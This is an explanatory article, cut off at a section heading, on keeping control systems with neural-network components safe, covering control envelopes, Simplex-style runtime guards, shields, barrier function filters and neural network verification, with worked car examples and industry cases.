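# Safety of systems that combine formally specified control rules with learned components

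## Control rules, safety proofs and learned components

A control system takes measurements from a physical process and sends commands back to it. Examples include thermostats, cruise control, autopilots and the equipment that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for such systems by hand, and for a few systems they have also proved mathematically that the rules never lead to an accident. Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) lists obstacle avoidance for ground robots, railway systems and ACAS X, a family of systems that tell aircraft how to avoid a collision. Researchers checked these systems with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from a fixed set of axioms. The correctness of its proofs depends on under 2,000 lines of its code.

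Designers now add learned components to systems of this kind. A learned component, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data or by trial and error. Such components steer cars, generate advisories for aircraft, and estimate positions and speeds from camera images. A proof about the written rules does not automatically cover a network that replaces those rules or supplies their inputs, so how much of the original guarantee remains is an open question.

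### A car that must stay above zero

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) introduces the method with a "cartoonishly simplified" example. The example is small enough to work through by hand and has all the parts of a proof about a real vehicle.

A car moves along a straight line. Its position p, in metres, must stay above zero, as if there were a wall there. Its controller chooses a velocity v, which takes effect at once, and a negative v moves the car towards the wall. The controller can choose again after at most T seconds.

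The **controller** reads the state of the system, here p, and chooses the next action, here v. The **environment model** consists of the equations and assumptions that describe how the world responds. Here the position changes at rate v (p′ = v), and at most T seconds pass between choices. The **specification** is a precise, checkable statement of what the system must or must not do. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report by verification researchers, describes the usual form, in which the system assumes that some properties hold and guarantees others in return. For our car, the assumptions are that T and the starting position are positive, and the guarantee is that p stays positive forever. This guarantee is a safety property in the technical sense, meaning a requirement that something bad never happens.

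Prebet and her or his colleagues could now write one particular controller and prove it safe.

They verify a **control envelope** instead, a rule that allows every action that is provably safe in a given state. For this car, the rule allows any v for which p + Tv, the car's position after holding v for T seconds, is greater than zero.

With p = 20 m and T = 0.5 s, the rule permits any v above −40 m/s. If the controller sets v to −30 m/s, the car is at 5 m half a second later, and the limit tightens to −10 m/s. If it then sets v to −9 m/s, the car reaches 0.5 m and the limit becomes −1 m/s. The car can keep approaching the wall indefinitely without touching it.

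The proof that this always works uses an **invariant**, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) gives three requirements: the invariant must follow from the starting assumptions, one round of control and motion must preserve it, and it must imply the specification. Here the invariant is p > 0 together with T > 0, so only the second requirement takes work to prove.

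If a round begins with p > 0, the car is at p + sv after time s, for any s between 0 and T. If v is zero or positive, p + sv is at least p, which is positive. If v is negative, the car is closest to the wall at the end of the round, so p + sv is at least p + Tv, which the rule ensures is positive. Either way, the round ends with p > 0, so the next one begins with p > 0 too. By induction, the car is safe after any number of rounds.

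In the notation of differential dynamic logic, the language that KeYmaera X works in, the whole claim fits on one line:

T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(controller; environment)*] p > 0

The star means "repeat any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The logic discards any run that fails a test in the rule, so a rule that permitted no action would pass the proof because there would be no runs left to check. The car's rule avoids this problem because it always permits v = 0.

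Because real vehicles cannot change speed instantly, the specification alone no longer works as an invariant. A car one metre from a wall at 30 m/s has not crashed yet, but if its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, it needs 90 m to stop. Its invariant therefore has to include the stopping distance. Mitsch and Platzer point out that a check on the present state comes too late for a car, because a program can halt when a condition fails but a car's motion cannot be undone. In Prebet and colleagues' highway model, the invariant for a car that follows another compares the positions where the two would stop, assuming the weakest braking that the rear car can count on and the hardest braking of the car in front.

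### Putting a network in the rule's place

A car that always picks v = 0 is safe but never moves. The envelope rules out dangerous actions but does not determine which of the remaining actions is good, and learning is attractive for making that choice. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, mention that a network can optimise passenger comfort, energy use and the frequency of collision warnings.

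A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning it is made up of straight-line pieces, which makes it easier to analyse than most.

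Designers often set the weights by reinforcement learning. The network acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each action. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high rewards more common. The definition in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) lists the reward and the set of unsafe states separately. Training discourages unsafe states only as far as the designer included a penalty for them in the reward, and only in situations that training covers. One of Prebet and colleagues' highway-driving networks was trained where the car ahead seldom braked hard. When the car ahead did brake hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 trials.

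The toy car shows how a network can pass some tests and still break the rule. Suppose the network has a single ReLU unit and outputs v = −max(0, 3p − 10), with T still at 0.5 s. At 5 m it outputs −5 m/s, within the limit of −10. At 9 m it outputs −17, where the limit is −18. At 20 m it outputs −50, where the limit is −40, and half a second later the car is five metres past the wall. A tester who tried only positions below 10 m would find nothing wrong. The fault is easy to see in the formula for one unit, but practical networks have far too many weights to check by reading them.

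### Three ways the proof stops applying

At 20 m, the network's output of −50 m/s is outside the envelope. The proof covers only controllers that follow the rule, so it does not cover this network. For the guarantee to apply, a network must output a v with p + Tv > 0 for every positive p, including untested positions.

The world can also differ from the model even when the controller follows the rule exactly. At 20 m the rule permits −30 m/s, on the assumption that the controller acts again within half a second. If the processor stalls and the controller takes 0.7 seconds to act, the car ends up a metre past the wall. The same happens within half a second if the controller commands a permitted −38 m/s but a slope makes the actual velocity −42 m/s. Platzer illustrates the general point with a joke: renaming the file for a proved model of a bouncing ball from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and proving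 it again doesn't make any car safer. The model is inaccurate even for balls, since it assumes that they lose no speed when they bounce.

Finally, the measured state can be wrong. Suppose the car is at 15 m but its sensor reads 20 m. A velocity of −35 m/s passes the check, because 20 − 17.5 is positive, and the car ends up 2.5 m past the wall. *ATOM-CBF* (2025), a paper on control with learned perception, describes the general problem, which is that the safety condition depends on the true state but the controller has only an estimate. This is easy to fix if the error has a known bound, but finding a trustworthy bound is hard. If readings are never more than 5 m off, for example, the controller subtracts 5 m before it applies the rule, and the limit at a reading of 20 m becomes −30 m/s.

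Stalled processors and bad sensors predate machine learning and also affect hand-written controllers. How much a learned component adds to these problems depends on what it does in the system.

### Three jobs for learned components

The most direct use of a learned component is to replace a rule. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, began with a large table. For each combination of seven quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, the table scores five possible advisories: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One version held 600 million numbers and took more than 2 GB, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a 2.4 MB network to imitate it. In simulated encounters, the network did better than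 the table on most measures of safety and efficiency.

The network was still a different rule from the table. When trained with an ordinary measure of error, it gave the same turn advisory as the table in only 72–74% of cases. A measure that penalised changes in the ranking of advisories raised this to 90–94%. Better average performance is a good reason to want the network, but a proof about the table would not carry over to it, because the two disagree in some states and the proof covers only the table's choices.

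Tesla made a similar replacement on a larger scale in 2024. According to the release notes quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*, a single network replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code for driving on city streets. The network was trained on millions of video clips rather than on an existing table. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla made the same change for highway driving at the end of September 2024.

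Other designers let the network act but add a trusted guard that checks each action and replaces it if it is not provably safe. On the toy car, a guard would compute p + Tv and substitute v = 0 whenever the result was not positive. This deals with actions outside the envelope but does not solve the other two problems, because the guard relies on the same model and reading of p. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend an arrangement of this kind, with a verified safe controller ready to take over.

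Waymo's driverless taxis use a similar guard. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. But Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning, so it is not the small, fully proved guard described in the theory.

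Learned components also supply perception, which may leave the written rule unchanged. If a network estimates p from a camera image, the check on p + Tv is only as reliable as that estimate. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) treats such a system as a loop of sensor, perception network, controller and physical motion. Properties of the whole loop are hard to prove because verification tools handle only networks of modest size and realistic sensors are hard to describe mathematically. Specification is also difficult because, as Zheng and colleagues note, safety requirements concern objects and the distances between them, while a camera produces pixels. They also note that a good score on a perception benchmark does not show that the whole vehicle behaves safely.

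One vehicle can combine several of these jobs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a learned driver that proposes paths, and a layer that checks those paths. If the learned driver and the checking layer depend on the same perception output, a mistake in that output can cause errors in both.

Engineers and researchers disagree about how to make these systems safe, and most take one of four positions. Some would leave the learned controller unproved and rely on a verified guard that can overrule it. Others, including Teuber and colleagues, would prove that the network itself obeys the envelope, so that it can run without a guard. A third group relies mainly on tests and operating records. Waymo, for example, also uses a checking layer but argues that nothing can substitute for fully autonomous miles. The most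 cautious would keep learned components out of safety functions and use them only where a mistake cannot cause an accident.

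## The case for a verified guard around an untrusted learned controller

A network that drives a car can have millions of weights, while the rule that keeps the car from hitting an obstacle can fit on one line. Supporters of a guard therefore focus their proofs on the rule and build a small trusted component that can block any action the network outputs. If the component always works, they don't have to prove anything about the network.

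The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. According to *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, by Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, its original purpose was to make upgrades to a running control system reliable. Engineers could try new software on live equipment because trusted software could take over. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose flight computers run a sophisticated set of control laws, with a simpler set based on those of the older Boeing 747 as a backup.

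Learned controllers gave the idea a new use. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that these controllers are often too complex for a rigorous safety proof. A proof about the guard gets no harder as the network grows, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they change the network. This is attractive in commercial aviation, where designers must deal with any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Hobbs and colleagues still want the guard to add to some existing confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

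### How the Simplex architecture works

Simplex has three parts. The advanced controller, here the neural network, performs well but is unverified. The fallback controller is simple and safe, and might do nothing except brake as hard as it can. The decision module checks the network's proposed action and selects which controller to use.

The fallback controller can keep the system safe only if it takes over in time. A car that hasn't crashed yet may already be too close to an obstacle to stop, so the decision module can't just check whether the current state meets the specification. It must check whether the fallback controller could keep the system safe forever from that state. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of such states the recoverable region. This region contains no unsafe states, and whenever the fallback controller acts in a recoverable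 state, the next state is recoverable too. For a rover that moves at speed v and brakes at rate b, a state is recoverable if the stopping distance, v²/2b, is less than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

A more capable fallback controller has a larger recoverable region. For example, a car that can steer around an obstacle can recover at a shorter distance from it than a car that can only brake.

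Each round of control then goes as follows:

1. The network reads the state and proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts where that action would put the system by the next check.
3. If the predicted state is recoverable, the module passes the action on.
4. If it isn't, the module discards the action and the fallback controller acts instead.

Phan and colleagues list three ways to do step 2. If the model gives one definite outcome, the module can simulate a single step. If the model allows a range of outcomes, the module can compute the reachable set, which is all the states the system could reach by the next check, and require every one of them to be recoverable. The crudest method ignores the proposed action. It shrinks the recoverable region by the greatest distance any action could move the system in one step, and switches to the fallback controller whenever the system leaves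 the smaller region. This method takes little computation, but it also overrides harmless actions.

The safety proof is a short induction. Suppose a round begins in a recoverable state. If the module accepts the network's action, it has checked that the action leads to another recoverable state. If the module rejects the action, the fallback controller acts, and the next state is recoverable by the definition of the region. A system that starts in the region therefore never leaves it, and because the region contains no unsafe states, the system never reaches one.

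In this argument, the network only supplies an action for the module to test. The test gives a correct answer for any action, so the proof needs no assumption about the network. The proof would hold for a random number generator, or for the highway network that crashed in 996 of 1,000 trials when it drove alone, although with that network the fallback controller might do much of the driving.

### A car approaching an obstacle

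Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s toward a fixed obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s². The decision module checks the car every 0.5 s, and the fallback controller brakes fully until the car stops.

If the network requests acceleration, the car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m in the half second before the next check and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/(2 × 5) = 44.1 m to stop, so the module can accept the request only if the obstacle is more than 54.35 m away. The module can accept a request to hold the speed steady if the obstacle is more than 50 m away, because the car travels 10 m before the next check and then needs 40 m to stop. If the obstacle is less than 40 m away, the car cannot stop in time even if it brakes immediately.

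The guard must keep the car out of that last zone, so it has to intervene while there still seems to be room. The table shows what happens when the car starts 80 m from the obstacle and the network always outputs full acceleration.

| Time (s) | Distance to obstacle (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed to accelerate safely (m) | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 80.00 | 20.0 | 54.35 | Accelerates |
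| 0.5 | 69.75 | 21.0 | 59.15 | Accelerates |
| 1.0 | 59.00 | 22.0 | 64.15 | Brakes |
| 1.5 | 48.63 | 19.5 | 52.03 | Brakes |
| 2.0 | 39.50 | 17.0 | 41.15 | Brakes |
| 2.5 | 31.63 | 14.5 | 31.53 | Accelerates |
| 3.0 | 24.13 | 15.5 | 35.23 | Brakes |

At 2.5 s the car has slowed down enough to accelerate briefly once more and still stop with 10 cm to spare, so the guard allows it. After that the guard rejects every request, and the car stops 10 cm from the obstacle, though the ride would be uncomfortable for passengers.

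### Handing control back and retraining the network

The burst at 2.5 s results from when the network gets control back, which the safety proof does not specify. Phan and colleagues write that in traditional Simplex, the fallback controller stays in charge forever once it has taken over. Under that rule, our car would stop and never move again. In the table, the network instead regains control as soon as an action passes the check, which is just as safe but makes the car lurch.

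Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex design hands control back to the network only after a stricter test. In one version, the module simulates the network in control for a number of steps and waits until the simulation contains no override. At 2.5 s the module would keep control, because the network would trigger another override half a second later. A simpler version waits until the state is a chosen distance from the point where the module would have to step in. The researchers found that the exact settings had little effect on the system's behavior. The settings don't affect safety, because the module never hands control back when the network's next action would fail the ordinary check.

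Neural Simplex also retrains the network after an override. While the fallback controller runs the real system, the network keeps proposing actions, and a simulator predicts the effect of each one. A proposal that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region receives a large penalty, and any other proposal receives a reward based on performance. The learning algorithm updates the weights from these samples, so the network is less likely to repeat its mistake when it regains control. Phan and colleagues did not train the network to copy the fallback controller because they expected that to worsen its performance. They tried the design on a rover crossing an obstacle field and on an artificial pancreas.

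Changing a controller's weights while it operates normally invalidates any proof about that controller. The Simplex proof still holds because none of its steps uses the weights.

### Doing without a verified fallback

The proof does use the fallback controller, which can be hard to verify. Maderbacher and colleagues complain that the original Simplex papers and many recent ones assume a verified fallback controller and a correct switching rule. They argue that skipping the work of verifying these forfeits the guarantee that Simplex is supposed to give. Verification is hard partly because the tools overestimate the reachable set. These errors can build up until the tool can no longer confirm that the set has stopped growing, which a proof for unlimited time requires.

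Maderbacher and colleagues' method starts with a small proved region and enlarges it during operation. When the advanced controller proposes an action that leads outside the region, the system tries to prove that the fallback controller could recover from the new state. If the proof succeeds, that state joins the region and the guard doesn't interfere there again. One example involves two connected water tanks that must never fill above 0.8 m. The specification also sets a deadline. If the level in the right-hand tank falls below 0.12 m, the controller must bring it up to at least 0.3 m within 30 time units. Maderbacher and colleagues believe they are the first to build Simplex systems for deadlines of this kind.

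*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for a verified fallback controller. Its decision module stores a plan, a list of commands that it has already shown to be safe forever. For our car, the first plan could be to brake to a stop and stay there. Every half second, the network proposes a command and the fallback controller adds a continuation, producing a plan such as "accelerate for half a second, then brake to a stop". The module simulates the whole plan. At 80 m the plan is safe, so the module stores it and the car carries out the first command. At 59 m and 22 m/s a similar plan fails, so the module discards it and continues with the stored one, whose next command is to brake.

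This proof is also by induction, but on the stored plan. The first plan is safe forever, and the module only replaces it with another plan that is safe forever, so the system always has a safe plan to follow. It stays safe even if both controllers are wrong. The fallback controller can be a neural network, because the module checks its output every time. If a controller crashes or a check takes too long, the module keeps to the stored plan.

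Mehmood and colleagues tested this approach on simulated groups of F-16s that had to cross a circle, with neural networks choosing the manoeuvres. In the 15-aircraft example they show, two collided when the networks had sole control. With the decision module in place, all 15 crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that resembled a roundabout.

The method requires more onboard computing, since the module has to check a whole plan in the time available. Each plan also needs a safe ending. A car can pull over and stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the researchers suggest that aircraft fly in circles that don't intersect.

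Even a module that rejected every new plan would satisfy the safety theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which states that the network keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to stay safe, the fallback controller always finds a safe continuation when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

### Shields computed as games

An algorithm can also work out the safe actions without being given a fallback controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) treats control as a game in which the controller chooses an action, the environment responds, and the controller loses if the system ever reaches an unsafe state. The algorithm finds the states from which the controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The resulting guard, called a shield, allows only actions that keep the system in those states.

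For example, suppose a car drives towards a wall along a track divided into cells, at a speed between 0 and 3. On each turn the controller can keep the speed or change it by one, and the car then moves that number of cells. The algorithm first marks the states in which every choice hits the wall immediately. These are one cell away at speed 2, and one or two cells away at speed 3. It then marks states in which every choice leads to the wall or to a marked state. Three cells away at speed 3 is such a state, because slowing to 2 leaves the car one cell away at speed 2. Another pass finds nothing more to mark, so the algorithm stops. The shield permits any choice that leads to an unmarked state.

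If another car were on the track, a choice would count as safe only if it were safe against everything that car could do.

The designer can place the shield before the learned controller, where it supplies a list of permitted actions, or after it, where it replaces forbidden ones. This kind of shield interferes as little as its model allows, because it rules out an action only when the environment could then force an accident. But the algorithm needs a finite list of states. Each quantity the designer adds multiplies the number of states, and the designer must represent real distances and speeds with these states without hiding a dangerous case.

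### Barrier function filters

A Simplex guard either accepts an action or discards it. A control barrier function filter makes the smallest change that keeps the system safe. The designer provides a function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. At each moment, the filter chooses the action u that solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h(x) · F(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

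Here u_des is the action the network outputs, and F(x, u) is the model's prediction of how fast the state will change. The left side of the constraint is the rate of change of h. Because α is increasing and α(0) = 0, h can fall quickly while it is large but can't fall at all once it reaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

For our car, h is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, or d − v²/10. If α(h) = h, the constraint limits acceleration to at most −5 + 5h/v. At 20 m/s, the filter allows full acceleration when the obstacle is at least 68 m away. At 60 m the car may hold its speed but not accelerate, at 50 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder, and at 40 m it must brake fully. Hobbs and colleagues cite such smooth, minimal corrections as one reason guards are becoming more popular.

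Full braking always satisfies this constraint, so the car's filter always has an action it can allow. For a more complicated system, the designer has to prove that such an action always exists, which is much the same task as finding a recoverable region.

The formula also assumes that the filter corrects the action continuously. With α(h) = 2h, the filter allows full acceleration at 54 m. A car that held this acceleration for half a second would have 43.75 m left and need 44.1 m to stop. A filter that runs at intervals therefore needs an extra margin.

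### Checking the model as well as the action

All these guards predict the effect of an action from a model. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, also generates checks on the model itself. It takes a model already proved safe and derives, with proof, the conditions the system must test as it runs.

One of these tests, the controller monitor, checks whether the proved rule permits the proposed action. The model monitor compares what happened with what the model allows. If our car accelerates at 2 m/s² from 80 m, it should be at 69.75 m and 21 m/s half a second later. A reading of 69 m and 22 m/s means something is wrong with the model or the sensors, and the fallback controller takes over. This comparison finds the problem only after the car has moved, so ModelPlex can also produce a prediction monitor, which checks in advance that the action stays safe under disturbances up to a given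 size.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues extended the chain of proof down to machine code in *VeriPhy* (2018). Proofs in KeYmaera X use exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. VeriPhy tracks a lower and an upper bound for each number so that rounding can't make an unsafe action look safe. A verified compiler produces code that provably behaves like the monitors and the fallback controller. The researchers ran this code on off-the-shelf robot hardware.

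Justified Speculative Control, which Fulton and Platzer introduced in 2018, uses these monitors while a controller learns. As long as the measurements match the model, the learner can choose only from actions proved safe. Once they differ, the safety guarantee no longer applies, and the algorithm lets the learner try other actions. This is reasonable in a situation nobody modelled. If a car's brakes have weakened, for instance, swerving may be better than the full braking that the original rule requires.

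### Guards in aircraft

The US Air Force already uses a guard on aircraft with human pilots. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student who passed out while flying an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, in another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which had been on these jets for less than two years, then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

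The untrusted controller in this case was a human pilot. Auto GCAS didn't need to know why the pilot had stopped responding. It only had to predict that the aircraft was about to hit the ground and carry out a manoeuvre that would prevent it. The rescue is good evidence that this arrangement can work outside a simulator, though a single rescue can't show how often a guard fails or intervenes needlessly. Hobbs and colleagues also list applications in road vehicles, air traffic control, walking robots and spacecraft, and they say run time assurance is emerging as the dominant way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems.

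Flight tests have also used learned software as the main controller. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, learned controllers flew a modified F-16 called the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. These tests relied on people to do part of what a proved fallback controller would do, so they support the Simplex argument less than Auto GCAS does.

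### NVIDIA's two driving stacks

The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a similar arrangement on ordinary roads. Its city driving assistant runs NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software. NVIDIA says DRIVE AV pairs a learned "end-to-end" stack (a complete set of driving software) with a safety-certified classical stack for perception and planning. The learned stack turns sensor data directly into a path for the car, while the classical stack does this through separate components that engineers can examine one by one. NVIDIA says that in the CLA, the learned stack handles the core driving and the classical stack adds redundancy and "safety guardrails".

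The system has already launched in China and North America. La Rocco reported in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* in October 2026 that Mercedes planned to offer it to selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich by the end of the year. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. On La Rocco's test drive, the car handled construction sites, cargo bikes and crossing pedestrians without the driver having to step in. But it took one right turn too briskly, and a cyclist had to swerve slightly around it. The combined system allowed that turn, whichever stack chose it.

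NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives much the same reason for a second stack as the supporters of Simplex do. Huang says of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's learned driving model, that "we don't know what it can't do" (Hawkins, 2026, *Nvidia’s head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*). He calls the combination unique, but Hawkins points out that other companies also combine learned driving models with explicit safety rules.

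It is less clear what happens when the two stacks disagree, because NVIDIA's executives have described it in different ways. In Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), a transcript of a January speech, Huang says that a "policy and safety evaluator" selects Alpamayo to drive if it has very high confidence that Alpamayo can handle the situation safely, and selects the classical stack otherwise.

Xinzhou Wu, NVIDIA's head of automotive, describes something closer to Simplex in The Verge's *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026). He says the classical stack tries to verify every path from the learned model at every frame. Ralf Herrtwich, also of NVIDIA, gave a similar but less specific account to the trade publication DVN (2026), saying that a reasoning stack generates human-like paths and a classical planning stack ensures safety.

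In a third version, the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the learned one. This description comes second-hand from RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), which summarises a demonstration by NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq.

These could all be partial descriptions of one mechanism, but they have different consequences for safety. Suppose the car is 50 m from the obstacle, travelling at 20 m/s, and the learned stack proposes a path that accelerates. A check like Wu's should reject the path. Under Huang's rule, the outcome depends on where the confidence comes from. If it comes from the learned model, a model that is confidently wrong keeps control, so the safety proof still needs an assumption about the network. Under Tariq's rule, the outcome depends on how the car weighs comfort against safety.

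Neither a product brief from NVIDIA (2025) nor the company's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* page gives the condition for switching to a fallback plan or the set of states from which the classical stack can recover. A diagram in the brief shows a "Validated E2E Plan" and a "Fallback Plan" as alternatives, along with boxes for "Anomalies and Uncertainty" and "Safety Guardrails". The safety page says that NVIDIA pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". SelfDrivingCars360 describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking.

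Certification also differs from the proof in Simplex. Wu says that engineers can verify each component of the classical stack under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. The standard governs how engineers develop and test safety-related systems, but meeting it doesn't establish that the fallback can return the car to safety from every state the learned stack might leave it in.

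Processing speed could also be a difficulty. Wu says that a classical stack usually takes several hundred milliseconds to turn sensor data into a path, while the learned one takes less than 100. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 6 m in 300 milliseconds, and a sound check would have to allow for any such delay.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee needs no assumption about the network, but it does need several about everything else.

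1. The system starts in a recoverable state. If someone switches on the guard when the car is 39 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the guard can't prevent the crash.
2. The check is correct. Whenever it accepts an action, the fallback controller or the stored plan must be able to keep the system safe from every state that the action could lead to.
3. The real system behaves as the model allows. Suppose the car accelerates with 54.35 m to go, and a wet road then reduces its braking to 4 m/s². It needs 55.1 m to stop from 21 m/s and has only 44.1 m. A model monitor can detect the weak braking, but perhaps not in time.
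4. The measured state is accurate, or the check allows for the largest possible error. Phan and colleagues assume that the controllers can read the full state, and they warn that reconstructing it from partial measurements is error-prone.
5. The guard acts on time and has the final say. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware, so that a crash in one of them doesn't bring down the guard.
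6. The specification covers every kind of accident that matters. The rule for our car concerns one fixed obstacle in front of it. A car that stops dead in a motorway lane satisfies that rule, even if a lorry then hits it from behind.

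## The case for proving that the network itself obeys the rules

A guard needs a safe action to fall back on, and some systems have no obvious one. When two aircraft are seconds apart, even flying straight may cause a collision. Whether an aircraft should climb or descend depends on the positions and speeds of both, so the fallback controller would itself have to be a collision avoidance system.

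The alternative is to prove, before the network goes into service, that its outputs always stay inside the control envelope. Researchers who have built tools for this include Guy Katz, Clark Barrett, Taylor Johnson, Stanley Bak and Samuel Teuber. A network with such a proof needs no guard to check its outputs. A failed proof is also useful, because it shows engineers where the network breaks the rule while they can still retrain it. Some researchers have worked on both proofs and guards. Bak also worked on Black-Box Simplex, and Teuber's co-authors Mitsch and Platzer developed ModelPlex.

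Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in changing wind. The network performed very well on average, but it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because it could not handle some unlikely winds. They found this only through verification, which is a good argument for proving that a network obeys the rules.

### How a verifier works

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the range, or to find an input that violates it. Testing can't give such a proof, because even a small range contains far too many inputs to try.

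Take a network with two ReLU units and one input:

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1

Suppose the specification is that y, the first unit's output minus the second's, must never be negative. The simplest method passes intervals through the network. The first unit outputs something between 0 and 1. The second receives a number between −0.5 and 0.5, so it outputs something between 0 and 0.5. The method therefore bounds y between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. This interval contains negative numbers, so the method can't prove the specification.

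The bounds are correct but loose, because interval arithmetic does not account for both units receiving the same x. For y to equal −0.5, the first unit would have to output 0, which requires x = 0, and the second would have to output 0.5, which requires x = 1.

The verifier can recover this fact by splitting the problem on the second unit, which is either off or on:

- If the unit is off, x is at most 0.5 and y = x, so y is between 0 and 0.5.
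- If the unit is on, x is at least 0.5 and y = x − (x − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5.

Together the cases give [0, 0.5], which proves the specification.

Each split can double the work, so modern verifiers first try to get better bounds without splitting. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit's output is at most x/2. That means y is at least x − x/2, which is never negative, so the proof needs no split. An upper bound on y also requires a line below the unit's output. Any line α(x − 0.5) with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. Raising the slope from 0 to 1 lowers the upper bound on y from 1 to 0.5.

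The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts such slopes automatically, then splits units where the bounds are still too loose. It won the field's main contest in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

Splitting also exposes the fault in the toy car's network from the first section, v = −max(0, 3p − 10), with half a second between choices. The envelope requires p + 0.5v to be positive for every positive p. When the unit is off, v is zero and the condition holds. When it is on, p + 0.5v equals 5 − 0.5p, which is positive only below 10 m, so the network breaks the rule at every position from 10 m upwards. A set of inputs that a verifier has found to contain violations, like this one, is called a **counterexample region**.

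If an engineer changes the weight of 3 to 1.5, then when the unit is on, the sum becomes 5 + 0.25p, which is always positive. The new network obeys the envelope at every position, including untested ones.

### What each kind of proof covers

**Open-loop verification** checks one input and output of a network. It might show that a network always advises a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It doesn't show that the turn prevents a collision, because the check doesn't model how the two aircraft move.

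**Closed-loop verification** checks how the network and its environment affect each other over time. The verifier starts with a set of possible states and bounds the actions the network could take in them. It then computes which states the system could reach by the next control step and repeats the process from those states. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard task in which a network controls a car when the car ahead suddenly slows down. The verifier must show that the gap between the cars stays large enough for five seconds.

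A proof that covers only the first five seconds does not show that the system is safe in the sixth. Extending the proof is hard because the verifier overestimates the set of states the system can reach, and these overestimates build up from step to step. In a 40-second spacecraft docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but the set computed by the verification tool CORA grew so fast that the tool could neither prove nor disprove safety.

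An unbounded guarantee covers all future time. Teuber and colleagues point out that cruise control has to be safe however long the trip is. The toy car example shows how to get such a guarantee with little computation. The check on its repaired network was only open-loop, covering one position and one velocity at a time. But the proof in the first section shows that any controller that passes this check keeps the car away from the wall forever, so the repaired network does too, with no need to simulate the car's motion again.

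### Carrying a proof from the rule to the network

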